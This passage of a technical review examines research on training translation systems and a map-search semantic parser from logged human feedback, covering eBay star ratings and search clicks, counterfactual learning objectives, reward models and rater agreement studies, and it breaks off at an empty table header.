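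| Chinese, weakly trained | per-sentence | 14.77 | +3.60 | +1.11 |
| | held-out | 9.34 | +0.92 | +2.31 |

Training on scores beat training on references in every comparison of per-sentence BLEU. But according to a footnote in the paper, over 95% of the feedback sentences had already appeared, with their reference translations, in the supervised training. The per-sentence gain therefore mostly measures how well ratings improve translations of familiar sentences. The comparison with references is also less informative, because the system had already trained on those references ten times and another pass could add little.

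Some of the model's per-sentence gain may also come from its samples becoming less varied. The measure scores random samples, and Bahdanau and colleagues had noticed that this kind of training tends to concentrate probability on single words. Samples can then improve even if the model's most probable translation stays the same. That would fit the weakly trained German system, which gained 7 points on its samples and only 1.6 on the test set.

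Held-out BLEU is the better measure of whether the systems learned to translate, and training on references improved it more than training on scores in three of the four comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that references improved the fully trained systems so little on per-sentence BLEU because those systems had reached their capacity. But the same training raised their held-out BLEU by 1.48 and 1.18, which counts against this explanation. Scores alone still raised held-out BLEU in all four cases, and they helped the fully trained German system slightly more than references did. That gain took about 167,000 simulated ratings, which would take people about 460 hours at ten seconds each.

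With five passes over the same sentences, the per-sentence gains grew to 6.73 for German and 4.56 for Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that repeated feedback on one sentence might not be available in every application. All the texts were TED talks, so the test did not involve a change of subject. The same algorithm did less well in the Amazon competition, where the product texts were new to the system. The organizers measured how far each entry fell short of a system trained on the hidden references. On that measure, Sokolov and colleagues found that a learning system from the Maryland team only came close to the team's non-learning system.

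### Results with distorted scores, and two readings of them

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the training with each distortion separately. Rounding the ratings did no harm as long as at least six different values remained. With only 0 and 1, the systems still gained at least one point of per-sentence BLEU, though for German that could be little more than a third of the original gain of 2.82. With skewed ratings, the systems kept at least 90% of the gain at most settings, and the worst loss was 35%, for Chinese with the harshest raters.

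Noise reduced the gains most. Noise with a fifth of the variance of human ratings did not reduce them, but at the full human level the systems lost about 30% of the gain, leaving roughly 2.0 points for German and 0.75 for Chinese. At higher variance the gains shrank quickly but stayed positive. Held-out BLEU followed a similar pattern, with losses when the scores were very coarse, very harsh or very noisy.

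Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their algorithm is robust, writing that under realistic settings its results "do not significantly degrade from a noise-free setting". Researchers associated with the Heidelberg group have interpreted the same experiments in opposite ways. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, counted the paper among the successes of learning from simulated feedback. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cited it as an illustration of "how badly machine translation systems can handle human-level noise".

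The numbers are closer to the first reading, since a system that keeps 70% of its improvement when its ratings are as noisy as those of crowd workers is handling noise reasonably well. But the sentence about realistic settings is too strong. Nguyen and colleagues fitted $\lambda=1$ to human data to make it the realistic setting, and the system lost almost a third of its gain there.

The simulated ratings were also easier to learn from than real ones in ways that a noise level doesn't capture. Each simulated rating erred independently, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that real errors probably depend on the sentence. Independent errors cancel out over 167,000 ratings, but shared ones, such as a general dislike of a clumsy source text, do not. Evidence of this kind supported the later, more pessimistic reading, as the same passage mentions eBay's logs of customer ratings, where noise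 may have prevented learning altogether. In the simulation, a translation with a higher BLEU score never had a lower average rating, but eBay had no such guarantee about its customers' ratings.

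## eBay's star ratings and search clicks, 2018

In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published the first attempt to improve a neural translation system with feedback from its real users, shoppers on eBay's Spanish site. Kreutzer ran the experiments as an intern at eBay, which supplied the feedback, the starting system and bilingual annotators. The shoppers saw product titles that eBay had machine-translated from English. Some rated a translated title from one to five stars, and others searched in Spanish and clicked on one of the translated titles in the results.

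Shoppers had left these ratings and clicks before the research began, so the new system had to learn offline, from a fixed log of what an older system had shown. Companies have good reasons to prefer offline learning. It lets them test an update before customers see it, and a system that updates itself after every rating is open to sabotage. In a 2020 overview of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a warning. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 after Twitter users taught it to post abuse.

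### Learning from a log without exploration

A log over-represents whatever the old system preferred to show. The usual correction is inverse propensity scoring, which divides by the probability $p_0$ (the "propensity") with which the old system showed each output. With $r_t$ for the logged score of translation $y_t$, the estimated average score of a new system is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{p_0(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

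Suppose the old system showed translation A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and that visitors score A at 0.4 and B at 0.8. A new system that shows A to 20% and B to 80% should average 0.72. Ten visits in the log average only 0.48, because eight of the ten visitors saw A. The correction multiplies each A score by 0.2/0.8 and each B score by 0.8/0.2, which brings the average of the ten to 0.72.

This works only if the old system showed B to somebody. Commercial translation services show everyone their single most likely translation, which is known as deterministic logging. The log then has no scores for B, and weighting can't supply them. Theorists had proved in 2008 that learning from a log is impossible unless the old system explored enough.

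Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried it anyway. ("Counterfactual" refers to the question of how a different system would have done.) They set $p_0$ to 1 for every logged translation, since the old system was certain to show it, and maximized what remains of the formula:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

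They named this objective deterministic propensity matching, or DPM. They hoped that the variety of the sentences would make up for the missing exploration. The German word "Zug" can be translated as "train" in one sentence and "draught" in another, depending on context, so a log with one translation per sentence can still contain several translations of the same word, each with a score. Earlier research on online advertising had similarly found that differences between visitors and pages gave enough variety to learn from. But Riezler pointed out in the Heidelberg University blog post that such variety comes with the data, and a learning algorithm can't increase it.

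### Two degenerate solutions and their remedies

DPM has a flaw even when the log is varied enough. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that a model can maximize the objective by giving every logged translation with a positive score a probability of 1. Each term in the objective is a score times a probability, so raising the probability of any translation with a positive score raises the total. Translations of different source sentences don't compete for probability, so at this maximum a translation scored 0.1 is as probable as one scored 0.9.

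The remedy is self-normalisation, which divides by the total probability that the model gives to the logged translations:

$$\frac{\sum_t r_t\,p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

This is a weighted average of the scores, so raising the probability of a bad translation now lowers the value. The table shows the calculation for a log of three sentences whose translations scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

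| Probabilities the model gives the three translations | DPM | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 0.90 |

DPM is highest in the second row, where the model has learned to repeat everything in the log. Self-normalisation removes that solution but introduces another degenerate one, shown in the last two rows. The value reaches its maximum once the model gives zero probability to every logged translation except one of the top-scoring ones, even if that one's probability is only 0.01. The translation that scored 0.5 gets zero probability even if it was the best possible translation of a hard sentence. The log contains no information about where the freed probability should go, so it may go to translations that are worse than the one users saw. Stopping training when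 the validation score peaks keeps the model away from this extreme but doesn't control where the probability goes.

Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a reward model $\hat r$, trained on the log. The result is the doubly controlled objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\Big[\big(r_t - \hat c\,\hat r(x_t,y_t)\big)\,\bar p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) \;+\; \hat c\sum_{y}\hat r(x_t,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x_t)\Big]$$

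Here $\bar p_\theta$ is the self-normalised probability, the model's probability divided by its average over the log. The sum over $y$ covers every candidate translation of the sentence, including those no user saw, so training can move probability from poor translations to the candidates the reward model rates highly. The part in round brackets corrects the reward model wherever a real score exists. The number $\hat c$ sets how much to rely on the reward model. It is 1 in the simple version, while in the other the researchers fitted it to minimize the noise, treating the reward model's predictions as a control variate.

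Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives with simulated scores on older, phrase-based translation systems. They logged each system's best translations of texts from a new domain, scored them with sentence-level BLEU, and retrained that system on the log. The table gives BLEU on the test sets.

| | German-English, TED talks | French-English, news |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 22.76 | 25.27 |
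| DPM with self-normalisation | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Doubly controlled, $\hat c = 1$ | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| Doubly controlled, fitted $\hat c$ | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuned on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On TED talks, training on scores for one translation per sentence gave about 70% of the improvement that training on reference translations gave. The reward model behind that result was a random forest of ten decision trees. Its predictions for single TED translations were off by 15 BLEU points on average, but the errors largely cancelled out, and its average prediction was within one point of the average score.

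The researchers also made a second log by sampling translations at random, as the theory requires. Learning from it gave almost the same gains, 2.09 points on TED talks with the fitted $\hat c$, and they concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice. That conclusion is safest for systems like theirs, which had only 12 or 14 weights, because every sentence in the log gives information about every weight. This is much less true of a neural network with millions of parameters.

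Predicting a new system's quality from a log worked less well, even with random sampling. Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 sampled translations to estimate the BLEU of the system tuned on references, then compared the estimates with its actual BLEU. The self-normalised estimate was 7.8 points too low on news, and the doubly controlled one with $\hat c = 1$ was 8.0 points too high on TED talks. Fitting $\hat c$ cut the error to about 1 point on news but left it at 6 on TED talks. The systems compared differed by less than 3 points, so a company could not have used these estimates to choose which one to launch.

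### What shoppers' stars measured

When a visitor to eBay's Spanish site moved the mouse over a translated title, the English original appeared with a five-star scale for rating the translation. The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and Kreutzer and colleagues used each title's average. Most ratings were high, and 40,064 titles (58%) had five stars.

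To test whether the stars measured translation quality, the researchers had three bilingual annotators rate a balanced sample of 1,000 titles on the same scale. The correlation between the annotators' average and the shoppers' average was close to zero, at −0.05. The annotators also hardly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

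The low kappa weakens the evidence against the shoppers. If three bilingual people with written instructions can't agree on a title, their average rating is noisy, and even a careful shopper would not match it well. Kappa is also a harsh measure for star ratings, because it treats a four and a five as just as far apart as a one and a five. The titles were also hard to rate because most of them are strings of keywords rather than sentences, so it is often unclear what a good translation would look like.

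Three more annotators saw 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and only had to say whether they agreed. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They mostly accepted the high ratings and rejected the low ones. That suggests that shoppers who gave five stars had often seen a good translation, and that shoppers who gave one star were often unhappy about something else.

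One rejected rating was for the translated title of a packet of seeds, "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". The Spanish title was "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation 1 star and the bilingual annotators gave it 4.66. The shoppers' rating was arguably more accurate, because the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple beans to the green ones, so a Spanish gardener could not tell which varieties were in the packet.

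Kreutzer and colleagues listed other things that might have influenced the ratings, such as the photograph beside the title, the product, the shopper's satisfaction with the purchase, or malice. Shoppers also had no explanation of what each number of stars meant, whereas the annotators' instructions reserved four and five stars for translations that kept all the information. If researchers knew who gave each rating, they could correct some of this by rescaling strict raters' scores and dropping erratic raters, as the Heidelberg group later did with paid raters, but eBay supplied only the average per title. Kreutzer reported in her 2020 thesis that eBay had switched the feature off.

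### Training on the stars

Kreutzer and colleagues started with a neural system trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs of public data, which included no product titles. It scored 28.38 BLEU on 1,000 test titles. They then trained it on the star ratings with neural versions of DPM and the doubly controlled objective. Self-normalising over the whole log took too much computation for a neural network, so they did it within batches of 30 sentences. They also subtracted the running average of past scores from each score, which the original objectives did not do.

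| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| DPM on the stars | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| DPM on randomly reassigned stars | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled, on the stars | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Ordinary training on all logged translations | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| Ordinary plus minimum risk training, all logged translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| The same, on a random subset | 34.16 | 48.12 |
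| The same, on five-star translations only | 34.35 | 47.99 |

Training on the star ratings with deterministic propensity matching (DPM) did not improve translation. When the researchers randomly reassigned the same ratings among the titles, DPM reached the same BLEU score, to two decimal places, as it had with the real ratings.

Training with the doubly controlled objective raised the predicted reward by 1.49 points, from 53.93, without improving the translations. BLEU stayed flat and TER worsened by almost 7 points. The fault was in the reward model, which assigned high scores to translations with serious errors. On held-out titles, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the shoppers' ratings and were off by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that minimizes squared error on ratings this skewed tends to predict close to the average for every translation, so its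 predictions do little to distinguish better translations from worse ones.

A simulation gave some reassurance about the algorithms. Kreutzer and colleagues had the starting system translate 62,162 product titles that had reference translations, then scored the results with sentence-level BLEU. The reward model predicted these scores well, with a correlation of 0.88. DPM now reached 30.19 and the doubly controlled objective 31.11, while DPM with reassigned scores stayed at 28.20. A version that could sample new translations and have them scored during training reached 31.78, so the lack of exploration lowered the best offline result by less than a point.

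The paper concludes that learning from the stars is equivalent to learning from noise. The simulation supports that, but it changed both the scores, which were cleaner, and the source of the translations, which came from the starting system itself instead of eBay's production system. DPM was also unreliable on neural systems even with perfect scores. On French-English news with simulated feedback, DPM scored 27.54, against 27.55 for the system before feedback training, and only the doubly controlled objective improved the score, to 28.20.

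### Why ignoring the stars worked better

The lower half of the table shows the methods that helped. Kreutzer and colleagues treated the logged translations as references and trained on them in the ordinary way, which gave 31.98. Adding minimum risk training, with five sampled translations per title scored by their BLEU against the logged one, raised this to 34.47 without using the ratings. Keeping only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The differences among the last three rows are not statistically significant, so filtering by stars did not measurably help.

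The starting system improved by copying the text produced by eBay's production system, which was much better at product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the effect to back-translation, a common technique of training on machine-made sentence pairs. Training on real references for 62,162 titles in the same way gave about 34.7, hardly more than copying the production system.

Ordinary training on every logged translation pushes all of their probabilities towards 1, the degenerate behaviour that self-normalisation was meant to prevent. Whether this does harm depends on which system produced the log. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiments, the system that learned had also produced the log, so copying it would have taught the system nothing, and all the information was in the scores. eBay's log came from a better system, and all the usable information was in the translations. DPM on the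 stars probably missed this benefit because it subtracts the average rating, so training pushes down titles rated below average instead of copying them.

The result also means that later studies need to include a run trained on outputs chosen at random. Without that comparison, a system's improvement after training on well-rated outputs is little evidence that the ratings helped. Kreutzer's thesis likewise recommends training directly on the log as the baseline for any future work on bandit feedback.

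### Search queries as feedback

The other source of feedback was clicks in eBay's search. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, searched the English listings and showed the matching titles translated into Spanish. When the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the query, its translation, the English title and the Spanish title. Kreutzer and colleagues discarded records where the translated query was identical to the original, or where the English title lacked over 90% of the translated query's words. That left 164,065 records, about 15% of the original collection.

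The researchers assumed that people searching for something will like a title that uses their own words, so they scored a translated title by the share of the query's words that it contains. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained "Bicicleta" but called the lock "Cerradura", a word for the lock on a door. That title scored 0.5. The formula in the paper instead divides by the number of words in the title, which would give 2 out of 16, or about 0.13, but the example and the score's name, "recall", both fit the share of query words.

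This signal also differs from the stars because the click only selects the records, and the score comes from the text of the query. A program can therefore score any translation of the title, including ones that no shopper saw, so this is no longer bandit feedback. The query is more like a fragment of a reference translation, written for free by a native speaker who knows the product's Spanish name.

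Scoring single words against the query also avoids spreading one score over a whole sentence. Each word $y_t$ gets a score $m(y_t)$ of 1 if it matches the query and 0 if it doesn't, and the researchers put these scores into minimum risk training:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{\tilde y \in S(x_s)}\prod_{t} q(\tilde y_t)\,m(\tilde y_t)$$

Here $S(x_s)$ is the set of five sampled translations of title $x_s$, and $q$ is the model's rescaled probability for each word. The product makes the trouble plain. A single word outside the query sets it to zero, so as printed, the objective rewards only those translations that consist entirely of query words. The best translation of a long title about a bicycle lock with a vibration alarm would be "candado bicicleta", and the shopper would never learn about the alarm. Kreutzer and colleagues noted this danger and added ordinary training on the logged translations, which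 penalizes a model for leaving out the rest of the title. (The weight of the ordinary training is 0.5 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix.)

They also loosened the matching rule, because shoppers misspell words and the model builds words from smaller pieces. A word counts as a match if it is within two edits of a query word, or slightly more for very long words. Unrelated short words can therefore match. For example, "de" (of) is two edits from "red" (network), so it would count as a match in a search for network cables.

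| Training on the search log | BLEU | TER | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| All logged translations | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| A random subset | 34.13 | 48.27 | |
| Only titles containing the whole query | 34.17 | 47.72 | |
| All, plus the word-by-word query reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

The last column, query recall, is the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles, measured on 2,000 held-out searches. The paper's text reports a 12-point improvement in query recall, but its table shows a rise from 45.96 to 68.12, which is 22 points. Copying the logged translations accounts for about 17 of those points, and the reward for the other 5. The production system's titles scored 65.33, so with the reward the new system scored higher than the system it had copied.

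The query reward raised BLEU by 0.13 points over copying alone. The paper reports this gain as statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the 6 points from copying. TER improved by 1 point. The reward most clearly improved query recall, the measure it directly rewarded. Better recall helps a shop because customers are more likely to recognize a product under the name they searched for, but it is modest support for the paper's claim that implicit feedback succeeded where explicit feedback failed.

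The paper gives examples of words the queries fixed. For a drill attachment, the starting system wrote "adjuntos", which means email attachments, and the new system wrote "accesorio". For a set of makeup brushes, the starting system wrote "galletas de maquillaje", which means makeup biscuits, and the new system used "brochas", a word that shoppers had typed. In the same title, however, the new system translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", a charitable foundation. In a title for men's and women's shoe boxes, it picked up the useful word "para" (for) from the queries but left out the reference to women.

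### Yes-or-no feedback on a map search

In the same year, Lawrence and Riezler (2018), two members of the Heidelberg group, did improve a system with logged judgments from people. The system in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* was a semantic parser, a program that turns a question into a database query. It answered questions about OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Like the translation systems, it was a sequence-to-sequence network, but it produced a query instead of a Spanish title.

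Correct queries and correct answers were both hard to get. Few people know the query language, and answering "How many hotels are there in Paris?" by hand would mean counting 951 hotels. Users can't judge the parser's answer either, because if it searched for restaurants by mistake, the number would look just as plausible.

Lawrence and Riezler turned each query back into a short form in plain language. For the hotel question, the form would list the town (Paris), the thing to look for (hotels) and the type of question (a count), with a yes and a no button beside each entry. Eight types of statement were enough to cover every query. Users could hover over a map label to see its description from the OpenStreetMap wiki. Their companion paper, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), calls the users proofreaders because they mark errors and don't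 have to correct them.

Nine people checked 995 queries, one person per query. They took 16.4 seconds on average and under 10 seconds for 728 of them, or about four and a half hours in total. They approved every statement in 531 of the queries. A script then traced each answer back to the symbols (tokens) in the query that had produced the statement, so the parser learned which part was wrong. The training objective adds up the log probabilities of the approved tokens and ignores the rest:

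$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} r_{t,j}\,\log p_\theta(y_{t,j} \mid y_{t,<j}, x_t)$$

Here $r_{t,j}$ is 1 if the user approved token $j$ of query $t$, and 0 if not. The parser was first trained on 2,000 questions with correct queries. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of all questions it answers correctly with the share of its non-empty answers that are correct. The simulated column uses a larger log of 22,765 questions, in which a program compared each query with the correct one.

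| Training | 995 human judgments | 22,765 simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting parser) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Ordinary training on fully approved queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| DPM, one score per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| DPM, one score per token | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| The same, with late normalisation | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method scored about one point higher than both the starting parser and ordinary training on the approved queries, a small but significant improvement. The gain in simulation was 6.96 points according to the paper's table, although the text gives 7.45, which suggests that more feedback would have helped more. With both human and simulated feedback, most of the questions that the parser newly got right had previously been given a wrong map label. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", for instance, the starting parser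 searched for retail land, and the trained one searched for florists.

"Late normalisation" was meant to make self-normalisation computationally practical for neural networks. It computes the total probability over the whole log using an older copy of the parser's parameters, refreshed four times per pass through the data. Because the older copy stays fixed during an update, the total only rescales the update. It therefore can't do what self-normalisation was meant to do, which is trade off logged queries against each other. Lawrence and Riezler accept that the method loses its formal justification and rely on its empirical results instead. With human feedback, it made no significant difference to the token-level method.

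The parser did not need the full correction because its feedback only marked each query as right or wrong. DPM's degenerate solution gives a probability of 1 to every output with a positive score. This is a serious problem when a poor output can have a positive score, such as 0.1. With right-or-wrong feedback, only correct queries have positive scores, so the parser should push their probability towards 1.

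The feedback was also much easier to give than eBay's. Anyone who has read the question can check a statement such as "Town: Paris", whereas a shopper has to combine grammar, missing details and word choice into one rating. Pointing to the error probably helped too, but one score for the whole query already gave a gain of 0.59 points with human feedback, so being able to answer reliably may have mattered more. *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) applied the same idea to translation by having simulated users highlight a correct part of a sentence. This beat sentence-level feedback by up to 2.61 BLEU points.

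Nine recruits who have agreed to fill in forms are also likely to be more careful than shoppers who came to buy something. Lawrence and Riezler hoped to build the form into the public map search, where users would have a reason to fill it in because it shows whether the program has understood their question, whereas an eBay shopper gains nothing by rating a title. It is unclear how reliable the answers were, because only one person judged each query, as would happen in a live service. The study also had no run with randomly reassigned answers, the check that had revealed the problem with eBay's star ratings. The questions were tidier than those of real users, since a program had produced most of the 28,609 in the collection by filling in templates with towns, places and map labels.

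## Student raters and a learned reward for translation, 2018

eBay's star ratings may have failed because the shoppers were unreliable, or because neural translation systems learn little from any human scores. To test this, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited their own raters and controlled what those raters saw, in a study presented in Melbourne in July 2018. Of the translation studies of the period, it comes closest to the recipe used for assistants, though it had no large pretrained language model and no KL penalty. People judged a small set of outputs, a reward model learned to predict their judgments, and a translation system then trained by policy gradient on the reward model's scores. The researchers ran this procedure once with ratings and once with choices between pairs, to see which kind of judgment works better.

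### The rating task

Two systems translated German TED talks into English. One had trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text, and the other had trained further on reference translations of TED talks. The researchers picked 400 sentences whose two translations were about equally long but differed most in how closely they matched the reference.

Sixteen university students, fluent in both languages, rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen other students saw the two translations of each sentence together and chose the better one, or "no preference". Neither group saw a reference translation. Both groups judged a quarter of the material twice, which showed how consistent each rater was. Kreutzer and colleagues do not mention whether they paid the students.

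If every student completed the form, as the published statistics imply, the 800 translations received about 16,000 ratings. At ten seconds per rating, that is about 44 hours of work.

### How far the raters agreed

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For star ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same translation. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole collection. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that ratings of the same translation differ as much as ratings picked at random.

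Suppose one rater gives three translations 3, 4 and 5 stars, and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2 and 3. Their ratings always differ by 2, so $D_o$ is 4. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0, although the two raters rank the translations identically. If each rater's own average is subtracted first, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1, and alpha rises to 1. Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for strictness by standardising each rater's scores, which isn't possible with choices between pairs.

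| Alpha | Ratings (16 people) | Pairs (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater | 0.28 | |
| After dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 left) | 0.39 (5 left) |
| After dropping disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves, average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

These values are low, though Kreutzer notes in her thesis that they are in the usual range for judgments of translations. Raters agreed with themselves more often when comparing pairs, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

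The gap between 0.51 and 0.39 is weaker evidence for ratings than it looks, because the researchers set a separate cutoff for each task, which kept half of the raters in one group and about a third in the other. When they instead removed the items that raters disagreed about most, pairs came out slightly ahead. The 2018 paper accordingly describes the reliability of the two tasks as comparable. Two years later, however, Kreutzer and colleagues cited only 0.51 and 0.39 in their overview of offline learning, and concluded that the common belief that pairs are easier to judge was false for translation. The students had found pairs slightly easier, giving that task 5.7 on a scale where 10 is very easy, against 4.8 for the ratings.

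Some pairs were easy to judge and others nearly impossible. All fourteen raters preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". They split eight to six on two versions of a sentence that differed in little more than "offered the people something between" and "offered people anything between". Students who gave ratings found it hardest to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to score a long sentence with one serious mistake.

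Comparing two translations can also reveal faults that are easy to miss in one alone. In one of Kreutzer's examples, the general system translated only the first of two German sentences, as "I have a plan for it." That looks acceptable on its own, but much worse beside a version that includes the second sentence.

### Two ways to fit the reward model

The reward model was a neural network that read a German sentence and an English translation and returned one number, $\hat r$. To fit it to ratings, the researchers averaged the standardised ratings of each translation, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and minimized the squared error:

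$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(y_i) - \hat r(y_i)\big)^2$$

For pairs they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Christiano and colleagues had already applied to video clips. It turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first output:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_1)}}{e^{\hat r(y_1)} + e^{\hat r(y_2)}}$$

If the reward model gives two translations scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the formula predicts that 60% of people prefer the first. If nine of the fourteen raters (64%) actually prefer it, training widens the gap between the scores from 0.4 towards 0.59, where the prediction matches the vote. Scores of 10.8 and 10.4 would also give a prediction of 60%. Pairwise comparisons therefore show how far apart in quality two translations of the same sentence are, but not whether both are good or both are bad.

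A neural network can easily memorize 800 labels without learning anything general, so the researchers added auxiliary data. The general system produced nine translations for each of 10,000 sentences from its own field, and the researchers scored these 90,000 translations against references with sentence-level BLEU. About four in five training batches came from this data.

Kreutzer and colleagues then tested whether the reward model ranked 1,314 new translations in the same order as TER did. A perfect reward model would have a rank correlation of −1, because lower TER is better. Both correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the model fitted to ratings and −0.13 for the one fitted to pairs. When the researchers replaced the human judgments with BLEU scores for the same 800 translations, the correlations were −0.26 and −0.13.

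Several features of this comparison put pairs at a disadvantage. The 800 translations gave 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The test also ranked translations of different sentences against each other, and pairs contain no information about that. The auxiliary data may have added another problem. The researchers simulated preferences by putting BLEU scores between 0 and 1 into the Bradley-Terry formula, so a perfect translation got only a 73% preference over a worthless one, while a unanimous human vote counted as 100%. If the auxiliary pairs got their labels from this formula, the network had to fit two incompatible scales at once, whereas the ratings and the BLEU scores both ran from 0 to 1.

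### Training against the reward model

Training started from the general system, which scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. For each sentence, the system sampled five translations, the reward model scored them, and a policy gradient step updated the system after subtracting the running average from each score. The researchers lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, so a word twice as probable as another was drawn four times as often. This kept the samples close to the system's best guess, where the reward model was more likely to be accurate. The KL penalty in the assistant recipe has a similar purpose, but it also limits how far the system itself can drift over many updates.

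| Training | BLEU, human feedback | BLEU, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The 800 logged scores alone | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| A fresh score for every sample | | 32.5 |

Ordinary training on TED references reached 34.3. The rating-based reward model closed about 15% of the gap to that score, roughly twice the gain from using the same ratings without a reward model. Human and simulated feedback led to almost the same results, which suggests that the raters' noise did little harm and that 800 labels were too few.

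That similarity may instead arise because most of the reward model's training examples were the same in both columns, and they were BLEU scores. The study has no run with a reward model trained on the auxiliary data alone, and none with the ratings randomly reassigned, the check that had revealed the problem with eBay's star ratings, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings. Even the half-point gain from logged scores is ambiguous, because half of the logged translations came from the system trained on TED references, and copying them could help a little whatever the ratings were.

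The paper presents reliable feedback as the key to successful learning, but its filtering experiment gives this claim little support. Dropping the inconsistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51, but the translation system still scored 28.1, probably because averaging sixteen people's ratings had already removed most of the noise. Kreutzer's thesis leaves open how reliability relates to improvement in general.

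Ratings beat pairs by 0.3 BLEU, on one language pair and one kind of text. Pairs also lost by 0.4 when the feedback was simulated and no rater could be inconsistent, so the way the researchers fitted the pairwise model probably explains the gap better than any human difficulty with choosing. The researchers evaluated the trained systems only with automatic metrics. Kreutzer concedes in the thesis that people should ideally judge every system trained on human rewards, but calls this infeasible when there are many systems to test. The study justifies the group's complaint, in the 2020 overview, about "blanket statements" in favour of pairs. It doesn't establish that ratings are better in general, and a summarization study from the same period got better results with pairs.

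### Marking errors instead of correcting them

A rating for a whole sentence does not identify which words were wrong. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared asking people to mark the wrong words with asking them to correct the sentence. Ten native German speakers, most of them translation students, received 100 euros each to work on TED talks that a general system had translated from English. Each marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

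Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and twenty times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. The paper's conclusion overstates this saving as "several orders of magnitude". People were also harsher when correcting. They changed 26% of the words and left only 3 sentences alone. When marking, they flagged 12% of the words and left 273 sentences, about a quarter, unmarked. Some corrections were unnecessary. For "It was a thick forest", the system had written "Es war ein dicker Wald", using the word for a fat person or a thick book. The corrector rightly changed the adjective but also replaced "war" (was), which was fine, with the wordier "handelte sich um".

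Annotators cannot mark a missing word. They also agreed less when marking than when correcting, with an alpha of 0.20 against 0.54 on the share of each sentence that needed work. When they could choose, they marked 62% of the time, although six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

The system learned from the marks by maximizing a weighted sum of the log probabilities of the words in its own output, much as the map-search parser of 2018 had. Unmarked words got a weight of 0.5 and marked words −0.5, so training made the wrong words less probable. Giving wrong words a weight of zero, as the parser's training did, worked slightly worse. The table combines results from the paper with control runs from Kreutzer's thesis.

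| Training data (about 1,000 sentences unless noted) | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
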